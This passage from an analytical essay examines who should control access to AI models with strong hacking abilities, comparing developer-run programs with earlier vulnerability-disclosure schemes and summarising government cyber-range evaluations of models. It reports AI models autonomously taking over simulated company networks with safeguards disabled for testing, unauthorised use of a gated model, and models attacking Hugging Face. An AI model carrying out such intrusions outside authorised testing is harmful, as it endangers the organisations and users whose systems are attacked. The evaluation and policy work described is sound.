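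The 0.5% is invented, and real leaks aren't independent. If several members tend to leak together, for instance because they use the same contractor, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the table shows. The formula also leaves out the harm secrecy can do. In the Xen Project's *Security discussion* (2012), the developer George Dunlap pointed out that attackers look hard for unpublished flaws, so users who haven't been told about a flaw may already be under attack. He also thought that a list open to anyone might be hardly safer than quietly publishing the fix.

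Over a year, these figures make a leak from 200 organisations almost certain, which looks bad for a program with no end date. But unauthorised access to a model is easier to undo than a leaked flaw, because a developer can cancel a stolen login but can't take back an attacker's knowledge of a vulnerability. A small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) added that the group had reportedly not used it for cybersecurity and that Anthropic was investigating. The theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would be much worse, because the thief could run a copy that Anthropic could not switch off.

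### Paying to hear early

Security organisations were arguing about paid early access 25 years before Glasswing. Vixie's *Pre-Announcement* (January 31, 2001) proposed a fee-based forum for companies that built BIND into their products, operators of the internet's root and top-level name servers, and others ISC chose to admit. Members would sign strict nondisclosure agreements and get early warnings and private access to the code.

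The plan met angry objections. A message to NANOG (2001) quotes Vixie's reply on a network operators' mailing list that "nobody can pay for early warnings", only for access to early fixes. His announcement, however, had listed early warnings among the benefits. On February 4 he set out firmer rules. Public warnings would remain free and come no later than before, and ISC would close the forum if members tried to block publication to gain a competitive advantage. The original announcement had already allowed fee waivers for non-profit members.

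ISC chose members mainly by what they operated. A company that hosted 100,000 ordinary domains would not qualify, but an operator of a top-level domain such as .com would, because other sites become unreachable if its servers fail. ISC still kept some discretion, since a company with a million domains "may qualify". When asked why ISC got to decide, Vixie quoted its mission as a non-profit maker of free software, an answer that a developer selling the gated product can't rely on.

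The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a largely government-funded clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, went further. InternetNews' *Groups* reported that members of a new partner organisation, the Internet Security Alliance, would pay between $2,500 and $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, to receive warnings 45 days before the public. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* added that CERT/CC would not collect the money directly.

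Two years later, Next Generation Security Software, an 11-person firm that had published 49 security alerts in 2002, objected when it learned that CERT/CC had told paying sponsors about six of its discoveries before patches existed. In InternetNews' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, co-founder Mark Litchfield complained that others were profiting from the firm's unpaid work, and said it would send no more reports until CERT/CC signed a nondisclosure agreement. CERT/CC's manager, Jeff Carpenter, answered that the policy had been public for more than two years and that operators of critical systems sometimes should hear first. CERT/CC kept sharing early with trusted partners, including sponsors, and Litchfield's firm went back to publishing its findings itself.

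The traditional defence is a weak justification for this arrangement. A sponsor that learns of a flaw in someone else's product before a patch exists can protect itself, perhaps by switching the product off, but usually can't fix the product for anyone else. CERT/CC at least depended on researchers like Litchfield, who could take their discoveries elsewhere if they disliked how it used them. An AI developer whose own model finds the flaws needs such researchers' cooperation much less.

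### Xen's list and the small cloud company

In April 2012 a researcher told the Xen Project about a serious flaw. The project notified its early-warning list on April 17 and planned to publish on May 1. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Xen Project, 2012), the security team's own account, describes how one list member sought a delay. The member proposed a conference call of everyone on the list, exaggerated how many of them supported a delay, and put intense pressure on the employers of some of the security team. When this failed, it went to the researcher's employer, which asked for a postponement the night before the planned publication. Xen's policy let the discoverer set the date, so the team gave in less than four hours before it was due to publish.

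The embargo was planned for two weeks but lasted eight. By May 3, people outside the list had heard that something was wrong and were asking about it. The delay did some good, because the team discovered that its original patch was incomplete and replaced it. But companies that had been ready on time had to hold back the fix.

During the same embargo, a public cloud provider asked to join the list, but the team judged that it didn't meet the size threshold. A contributor to the Xen Project (2012) mailing list called that threshold "quite anti competitive". The list of members was public, and Stabellini (2012) asked why a customer would choose a provider that wasn't on it. Axios made the same complaint about AI companies in 2026, that whoever controls early access also helps decide who can compete.

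The Xen Project polled its community on who should be able to join its security disclosure list. According to *Disclosure process poll results*, 15 of 33 voters, mainly large service providers, liked the idea of restricting the list to software vendors and a few privileged users. Twenty liked a wide list that almost any genuine cloud provider could join. The rule adopted in June 2013 made hosting providers and vendors eligible regardless of size (Xen Project, *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*, 2013). The Xen Project (2015) later required applicants to apply in public, where others could comment, and said that members could normally install patches before publication.

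The project also limited its own discretion over whom to admit. In the Xen Project's *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list* (2021), the security team turned down France's national cybersecurity agency because it fitted none of the written categories, and explained that the team could not waive them. A small hosting company could still qualify under those categories. Under Anthropic's current rules, by contrast, an applicant can meet every listed requirement and still be refused.

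### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's secrets. This was serious for cloud companies, whose customers share machines. Project Zero told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. A core group of companies developed protections, and Intel later informed certain computer makers and cloud providers. The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but the news got out on January 3.

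Intel gave Congress a strong defence of telling only a few companies about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. It had seen no sign that attackers were using them, and it argued that telling more companies would probably not have produced protections any faster but would have made a leak more likely. The flaws had stayed secret for about six months, long enough for significant protections to be ready. In *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018), Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on Linux security, similarly said that if the news had broken in July, there would have been no fixes for months.

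Intel's judgement about who could help is more doubtful. Cook also recalled that work on the Linux fixes seemed to speed up once the kernel's maintainers learned of the flaws, around late October, four months after Intel did. Intel did not tell CERT/CC or its government counterpart, US-CERT, and both found out from the public announcement.

The largest cloud companies had known about Meltdown and Spectre for months, while smaller competitors such as DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH learned of them from the news and then worked together on a response, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. Staff at Divio, a small provider, disabled many functions and kept customers' sites online in read-only form. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer on the panel that Edge covered, described an "exclusive club" whose membership rules nobody understood.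 She noted that the excluded small companies also bought plenty of hardware from Intel.

Linux developers responded by writing a procedure for hardware flaws, which Thomas Gleixner presented at Kernel Recipes (2019), a developers' conference. Under *Embargoed hardware issues*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's response team can bring in any expert it needs, and the company that disclosed the flaw has five working days to raise a compelling objection. This takes much of the choice of experts away from the hardware maker. According to the documentation, the kernel project also gives no advance notice of finished fixes, which become available to everyone at the same time.

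Xen and Linux responded to the same complaint in opposite ways. Xen lets in nearly every genuine provider, while Linux tells only the people working on the repair. Neither project gives a cloud company an advantage just for being large. If AI developers copied Xen, they would admit any firm that met published criteria. If they copied Linux, they would give the model only to people repairing shared software, and JPMorganChase would have to wait like every other bank.

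### Microsoft changes what it shares

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can prepare defences for their customers. Microsoft notified these companies of a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on June 24, July 3 and July 7, 2025. Attacks began as early as July 7, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025).

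The timing made several experts suspect a leak, but it doesn't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, so the partners weren't the only people who knew about it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft investigated and, in July, limited what it shared with companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, a group that would include China. Those companies now get a general written description instead of sample exploit code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025).

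This is the closest precedent for the current AI programs. One company runs the program for its own product, offers different levels of access and changes the terms when it sees a danger. Anthropic's rules include the same reason for refusing access, that local law might force a customer to share it. A company can act faster than a community that has to vote. But Microsoft alone decided on the restriction, which covers every firm in the affected countries, whether or not the firm did anything wrong.

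### A model of paid warnings

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a public intermediary like CERT/CC with a commercial one that sells warnings to subscribers. In its mathematical model, a program has one flaw, and a well-meaning researcher and a hacker race to find it. Each can put more effort into the search. If the hacker wins, every user suffers. If the researcher wins, the public intermediary warns all users for free but pays the researcher nothing. The commercial one, which has no competitors, pays the researcher and warns only its subscribers.

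Let *a* be the researcher's chance of finding the flaw at some point in the program's life, and *b* the hacker's. Then:

- chance that the researcher finds it first = *a*(1 − *b*/2)
- chance that the researcher finds it first and the hacker finds it later = *ab*/2

If both *a* and *b* are 40%, the results are 32% and 8%. An honest intermediary's warning is useful only in the 8% of cases where the hacker also finds the flaw, so a user who stands to lose $1,000 would pay at most $80 for a subscription. If the intermediary instead protects its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, hackers can attack everyone else in all 32% of cases, and the same user would pay up to $320. With the same search effort, the leak makes the subscription four times as valuable by increasing the risk to non-subscribers.

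Paying researchers makes them search harder, which also discourages hackers by making them less likely to find flaws first. But by Kannan and Telang's formula, only the third of users with the most to lose find the monopolist's best price worth paying. When the monopolist can leak information about flaws, users almost always do worse than under the public intermediary. If searching is expensive enough, this is true even when nobody reports flaws to the public intermediary. When the monopolist can't leak, the public intermediary still does better if volunteers report flaws often enough, because it passes their warnings on to everyone free. The best arrangement in the model is a public intermediary that pays for discoveries and warns everyone.

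Kannan and Telang's most striking result depends on the intermediary leaking flaws to frighten people into subscribing, and there is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI does this. An honest commercial intermediary is a better comparison, and it comes out ahead when volunteers find little by themselves. Volunteers had missed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years, which is some evidence for the programs' defenders. Kannan and Telang also assume that non-subscribers stay exposed after the researcher's discovery, whereas a Glasswing member that repairs the Linux kernel protects people who have never dealt with Anthropic.

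The model still partly supports the critics. In it, an honest intermediary with no competitors does best by serving a minority, although AI developers restrict their customers mainly by vetting them, not by charging high prices. The model also finds that a public arrangement beats both alternatives. Anthropic suggested in April that, in the medium term, an independent body might be the ideal home for continued work on large security projects of this kind.

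### Biology has no patches

The defence from security practice works because the people who are told about a flaw early can fix it. Google, for example, can repair its browser once and send the repair to all its users. Nobody can do this for the human body, so if a model helps someone design a more dangerous virus, there is no maintainer to notify and no later date at which publishing the design becomes safe.

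Early access might still help scientists develop a vaccine or a drug. But they would have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people one at a time, while the information needed to make the virus could spread in minutes. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes a virus harder to build but leaves people just as vulnerable to it. Because there is no repair to wait for, the information has to stay secret for as long as the danger lasts. A developer that restricts access to biology capabilities therefore has to defend a lasting restriction and its own right to decide who is exempt, since it can't present the program as a head start for people who will soon make everyone safe.

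## The case for the developer as a responsible gatekeeper

When no repair is coming, a developer needs another reason for deciding who may use a dangerous capability. The main one is an argument by elimination. A developer with such a model can release the capability to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or choose who gets it, and defenders of gated access think choosing is the best of the three.

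### Release, withhold or choose

Releasing the capability to everyone would do most to limit the developer's power, because nobody would need the developer's approval to use it, but it would also give criminals the same tool as hospitals. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it argued that AI had sharply reduced the cost, effort and expertise needed to exploit software flaws. If so, a general release would be most useful to attackers who had lacked skilled people.

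Withholding a model keeps its capabilities from attackers only until someone else builds a similar one. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast is right, a developer that kept its model to itself would waste time that defenders could have used to prepare.

The developer could use that time to search for flaws itself, as Anthropic did before Glasswing, when it found thousands in a few weeks. But by June, Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and patching them. That work needs people who know the software, and most of them don't work for the developer.

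| | Misuse by outsiders | Help for defenders | Concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release to all | Anyone can attack with it | Anyone with the staff and money can use it | Lowest |
| Withhold from all | Little, until a rival releases an equal | Only what the developer does itself | The developer is the sole user |
| Choose | Some, through mistakes, theft and bypasses | Admitted customers, and people who use the software they repair | The developer and its customers can use it, and the developer controls admission |

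Withholding Mythos would have left it with a single holder, which Davidson and colleagues strongly oppose. Gating spreads the capability, but it also gives the developer customers it can make demands of, which withholding would not. A private monopoly on the best hacking tool is probably the greater danger, so gating's defenders are right that it concentrates power less than withholding would, though the difference is smaller than the number of users suggests.

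Some people without access to Mythos Preview accepted the restriction. One of them, the independent software developer Simon Willison, thought the security risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

The argument has a gap, though, because there are more than three options. A developer can also sell everyone a version with the dangerous parts blocked, or run the model itself and hand over the results. Both reduce the number of people whose access someone has to decide on. At the beginning of June, Anthropic knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to release a Mythos-level model generally. The strict filter on Fable 5, released a week later, suggests that Anthropic decided to release with strong safeguards and make them more precise later.

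The argument also doesn't settle how many users to admit. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's April action plan rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the tools to a small number of selected organisations. More importantly, ruling out release and withholding shows that access should be gated, but not that the developer should decide who gets it, since somebody else could make that choice.

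### Using a model without possessing it

The technical idea behind the gate is older than these programs. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle way between publishing an AI system and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the system and lets people interact with it at arm's length, preferably through an online service. The developer has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from removing those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

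Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards in private for as long as they like. A customer who can only send requests to the developer's servers has far fewer ways to get around the safeguards, and the developer can tighten a filter overnight.

The same arrangement makes the developer's control permanent. Unlike a toolmaker that has sold a drill, a developer can keep changing the terms on which a customer uses its model. Shevlane recognised that structured access could centralise power and discussed having outside bodies set the rules. In 2026 the developers adopted the arm's-length interaction but set most of the rules themselves.

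### Promote, manage or deny

Structured access explains how to control use, but a developer also needs a way to decide whom to admit. Differential access, a strategy that researchers set out for hacking capabilities in 2025, starts from the aim of giving defenders an advantage over attackers. A developer that follows it has to count what a refusal costs defenders as well as what admission might give attackers. It can take one of three approaches, or blend them:

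- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, the developer makes the model widely available and may pay or help defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** For medium-risk capabilities, it checks identities and gives different groups different levels of access.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous capabilities, it admits only a few defenders, under close monitoring. In the extreme case only the developer and governments have access.

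The developer chooses which defenders to admit based on the model, the defenders and what it wants them to achieve. It can rate the model's hacking skills in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state) and take the highest rating as the overall one. It rates defenders on how much damage an attack on them would do and on whether they can use the model effectively and keep it safe. It then chooses between candidates according to its goal. If the goal is to repair widely used free software, for instance, it would admit the software's maintainers before a power company.

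These ratings conflict for a hospital with outdated computers and no security team. Society badly needs it to withstand attacks, but giving it a powerful hacking tool is risky. The strategy recognises that strict access can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, and that badly designed tiers might lead to lawsuits. It responds mainly by favouring defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. It also proposes that whoever operates the model, perhaps a government, run simulated attacks on behalf of organisations that don't use it themselves.

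That is a reasonable answer for the hospital, but it doesn't help a small security firm that loses the hospital's business to a competitor admitted to the program. It may even leave the firm worse off, because the developer now has a good reason it can give publicly for preferring the larger supplier.

Differential access also gives developers reasons to loosen restrictions over time. As defenders fix existing flaws, developers can safely give the tool to more of them. Once freely downloadable models match the tool, keeping it from honest users achieves little. A developer that cited this strategy when it restricted a model would therefore owe outsiders an explanation of when the restriction should end.

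### When a gatekeeper is worth having

Lawyers have a more general test. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who could have prevented someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions:

1. The wrongdoing is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it.
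2. Private incentives to guard the gate are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the wrongdoing reliably, whatever wrongdoers prefer and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost.

Hacking fits the condition about penalties well, because many attackers work for foreign states or live in countries that won't extradite them. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and estimates that cybercrime of all kinds might cost the world around $500 billion a year.

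Private incentives are harder to judge. Both companies built gates before any law required them, sometimes to their own disadvantage. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse. But a developer earns money from every customer it admits and bears only part of the loss if one of them attacks a power station. The law doesn't need to compel a developer whose incentives are good enough. Where they are too weak, Kraakman's reasoning supports a legal duty to act as a gatekeeper, with somebody checking how well the developer does it, rather than the freedom developers now have to set the rules.

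Some detection is affordable. Identity checks are cheap and can be largely automated, but they reveal little about what someone intends. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who watch and influence their clients over a long relationship. An AI developer acts as a bouncer when it reviews an application and as a chaperone when it monitors what the customer does afterward.

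Chaperoning requires the developer to see the customer's work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that customers of its more permissive models might face limits on "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the company doesn't store their requests. A security testing firm's requests may describe unfixed security flaws in a client's network. Storing them is the kind of burden on innocent people that Kraakman counted against gatekeeping, and it falls partly on clients who never applied for access.

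### A gate that nobody can walk around

The condition about reliable prevention is the most problematic. If a criminal whom Anthropic rejects can get an equally good model elsewhere, Anthropic's checks protect nobody and inconvenience honest applicants. If the criminal has nowhere else to go, an honest applicant may not either, and Emerson's conditions for dependence then hold.

Defenders therefore can't argue that the gate protects the public because no equal model is available, and also answer complaints about power by telling customers to buy an equal model elsewhere.

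There is a partial escape, because attackers and honest customers don't need to have the same alternatives. Several developers could sell comparable models and all check their customers carefully. Suppose that each wrongly admits 5% of the attackers who apply and wrongly rejects 20% of the honest firms, that its mistakes are independent of the others', and that everyone applies to all *k* developers:

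- chance that an attacker gets in somewhere = 1 − 0.95^*k*
- chance that an honest firm is rejected everywhere = 0.2^*k*

| Developers | Attacker gets in somewhere | Honest firm rejected everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.03% |

With these invented figures, a second developer admits four out of five honest firms that the first one turned away, but it doubles the attackers' chances of getting access. That may be a good trade for a tool that helps people break into websites. The case for a single strict gatekeeper is much stronger for a tool that helps design a pandemic virus, because doubling the number of dangerous users could be intolerable.

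Developers' screening mistakes would be correlated. If they all ask for the same credentials, they will all reject a legitimate consultant who lacks them and accept an impostor who forges them well. Developers could share a list of banned customers to keep attackers out, but then a firm banned by mistake would lose access to every supplier. A single careless developer would also undo the others' screening, since attackers would apply there first.

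### Banks, pathogens and synthetic DNA

Other industries also check customers before they hand over something dangerous, and they differ in who writes the rules.

| | Who checks the customer | Who writes the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | The bank | Legislatures and financial regulators |
| Dangerous pathogens in the US | Government agencies | Congress and the same agencies |
| Synthetic DNA | The seller | Largely the sellers, with government guidance |
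| Gated AI models | The developer | Mostly each developer for itself |

The law requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require other gatekeepers to report to regulators as well. The paper describes the anti-money-laundering rules that inspired the proposal as effective. A bank that files a report passes part of the judgement to a public authority. But public rules can make gatekeepers too cautious. Regulators punish banks for serving criminals but seldom for turning honest customers away, and some banks have responded by dropping whole categories of customer, such as money-transfer firms.

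Suppliers of pathogens have much less to decide. An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus has to register with a federal agency, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. The government took on this job after a private gatekeeper failed. In 1995 a culture collection filled a mail order for plague bacteria from Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white-supremacist ties. The following year Congress ordered controls on such transfers.

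Sellers of synthetic DNA are the closest parallel to the AI developers, and Shevlane briefly compares their screening with structured access. A group of large sellers agreed in 2009 on a common way of checking customers and the genetic sequences they order, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. Private firms can evidently start such a system before the state does. But the DNA sellers agreed on shared rules and screen largely for pathogens that governments already control, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves what counts as dangerous and who counts as trustworthy. A refusal by a leading AI developer may also do more harm, because a security firm may lose a tool for its everyday work, while a laboratory turned down by one DNA seller loses an order.

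### Two principles that met in practice

The two companies began with different criteria for choosing members. Anthropic selected Glasswing's members by how much harm an attack on them would do. This makes sense if places are scarce, because securing an operating system helps more people than securing a local clinic. It also favours large organisations by design. A firm with 10,000 customers could be honest and competent and still be left out because an attack on it would harm too few people.

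OpenAI asked mainly whether it could trust the applicant. A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI denied that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed giving legitimate defenders of any size access through objective criteria and identity checks, which would be automated over time. Its researcher Fouad Matin went further in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

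Clear criteria limit favouritism, and an applicant who knows them can tell whether the company has followed them. But automating the rules does not make control less centralised, because OpenAI still wrote the criteria and decided which model each level of trust would unlock.

OpenAI also started with a chosen group, limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber, the permissive model it announced that day, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in the wider program. Eight were large banks or investment firms, and five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defenders, starting with smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits, so the list of well-known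 names understates the program's reach.

At the end of April, OpenAI was still arguing that it was wrong to restrict such systems to a limited group of approved partners (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). Within weeks, according to Neowin, it released GPT-5.5-Cyber only as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. Astra's staged release in September followed the same pattern. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and said that Astra would refuse a broader range of requests from accounts OpenAI judged higher-risk.

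Anthropic, by contrast, moved to widen access. In June it was already planning to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations through its verification program, and by October it had replaced invitations with applications. It also started a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help the maintainers of free software. The credits make it easier for poorer defenders to get help, and those defenders also learn to work with Claude by using them.

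By the autumn, both companies were verifying a fairly broad group of defenders and reserving their most permissive access for a much smaller one. The models' risk explains more of this than either company's philosophy does. OpenAI became more selective as its models became more dangerous, while Anthropic became less selective as it gained experience with filters and vetting. Two rivals with different starting points arrived at similar arrangements, which is encouraging for supporters of the programs but less so for anyone who hoped competition would give applicants a real choice of rules.

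### Good conduct and the right to decide

A developer could apply sensible criteria honestly and still face the objection that nobody gave it the authority to do so. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) raised this problem about internet companies, arguing that private gatekeepers can take on roles that traditionally belong to public bodies without accepting the accompanying norms of public service. She also objected that theories of gatekeeping treat the people subject to it as possible wrongdoers and pay little attention to their rights.

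Laidlaw was concerned with free expression and democratic debate, and access to a tool that writes exploits is hardly a comparable right. Her point about accountability still applies, though. If Kraakman's conditions were the only test, Anthropic's mistaken rejection of an honest firm would be just a drawback to weigh against the benefit of stopping attackers. If the firm were also treated as having rights, it could expect reasons for the rejection and a fair hearing.

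In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo studies laws that make companies police other companies, and warns that badly designed laws create "unaccountable authority". The state has at least given those companies their job, whereas Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members without a public mandate.

Defenders reply that no public body was ready to decide who should get access. By mid-April, OpenAI had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. They could examine what the model did, but judging which banks and hospitals should have it was a separate task. In June, hours after Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion, President Trump signed what CyberScoop called a scaled-back order on AI security. A developer that refused to choose until a competent authority existed would in effect have been withholding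 the model, with the drawbacks that entails.

This is a good answer for April. A passer-by can direct traffic after a crash without permission, but is expected to stop when the police arrive. By mid-June the US government had shown that it could force Anthropic to suspend both Fable and Mythos, though it had no published criteria for deciding whom to admit. Since October it has helped review new applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. A public role in admission is therefore possible, at least for a small number of applicants and for organisations willing to accept the government's judgement. Anthropic still decides alone in the lower tiers, where most applicants will be, and the emergency in which the program began explains this less well each month.

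## Can customers get the same capability elsewhere?

A developer isn't an essential intermediary if its customers can get something as good from somebody else. How long they have to wait depends on who they are. A bank that any developer would admit only has to wait for one rival to catch up with the leader. A testing firm that every developer rejects, or a criminal, has to wait for an open-weight model, which anybody can download, modify and run. In 2026 the bank's wait was a few weeks to a few months, depending on the test. The latest estimate for open-weight models is six to seven months.

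### Attacks on simulated companies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A model starts with access to part of the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack without human help. In a range called The Last Ones, it has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI deliberately left a route through the network, nobody defends it, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

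Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would attack the equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges by May.

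AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run.

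| Result published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
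| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. In effect, they started as attackers who already had a foothold but no login credentials.

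AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far, so a customer deciding between OpenAI and Anthropic can't use it to compare their models.

### The closest rival

OpenAI matched Anthropic's April result on The Last Ones within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't keep this ability to itself for long, because its competitors will acquire it while trying to build better programming assistants.

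The April tie made OpenAI look closer than it was, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing members received. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI was therefore perhaps four or five months behind at writing exploits. This figure is rough, since Epoch AI's 90% ranges are 3 to 13 months ahead of trend for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

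CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, gives a longer series. Models have to carry out attacks from start to finish, and the score is the share of runs they complete. These figures come from Epoch AI, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic:

| Released in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Mythos Preview, 29.2% | |
| June | Mythos 5, 36.7% | |
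| July | | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27% |
| September | Mythos 5.1, 61.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 59% |
| November | Mythos 5.2, 76.3% | GPT-6 Cyber, 61% |

In June, Irregular told Epoch AI that different developers' scores were comparable, but Anthropic now notes that each developer's scores come from different tasks, so comparisons between the two companies are less reliable than comparisons among one company's models. The scores suggest that OpenAI was roughly level with Mythos Preview after three months, that the two companies were close in September, and that Anthropic then moved ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later in November, has no score here.

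OpenAI also sought customers whom Anthropic hadn't admitted. In April, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, did not have Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign government offices.

### Models that anyone can download

A rejected applicant can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval, and its developer can't withdraw it later. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

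AISI got the lower figure from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best models from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such ranges. The downloadable models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

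Later in July the lag appeared to shrink. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. It came out about 100 days after Mythos Preview, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the result for Opus 4.6, a model from February. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The two institutes also asked models to write exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 was thus about three months behind on The Last Ones by its best attempt, about five months behind by its average, and further behind at writing exploits.

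Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, from October 16. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 had at best just caught up with Mythos Preview. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability, so they seem to be further behind at hacking than at most other things.

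A model can be useful without being the best. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

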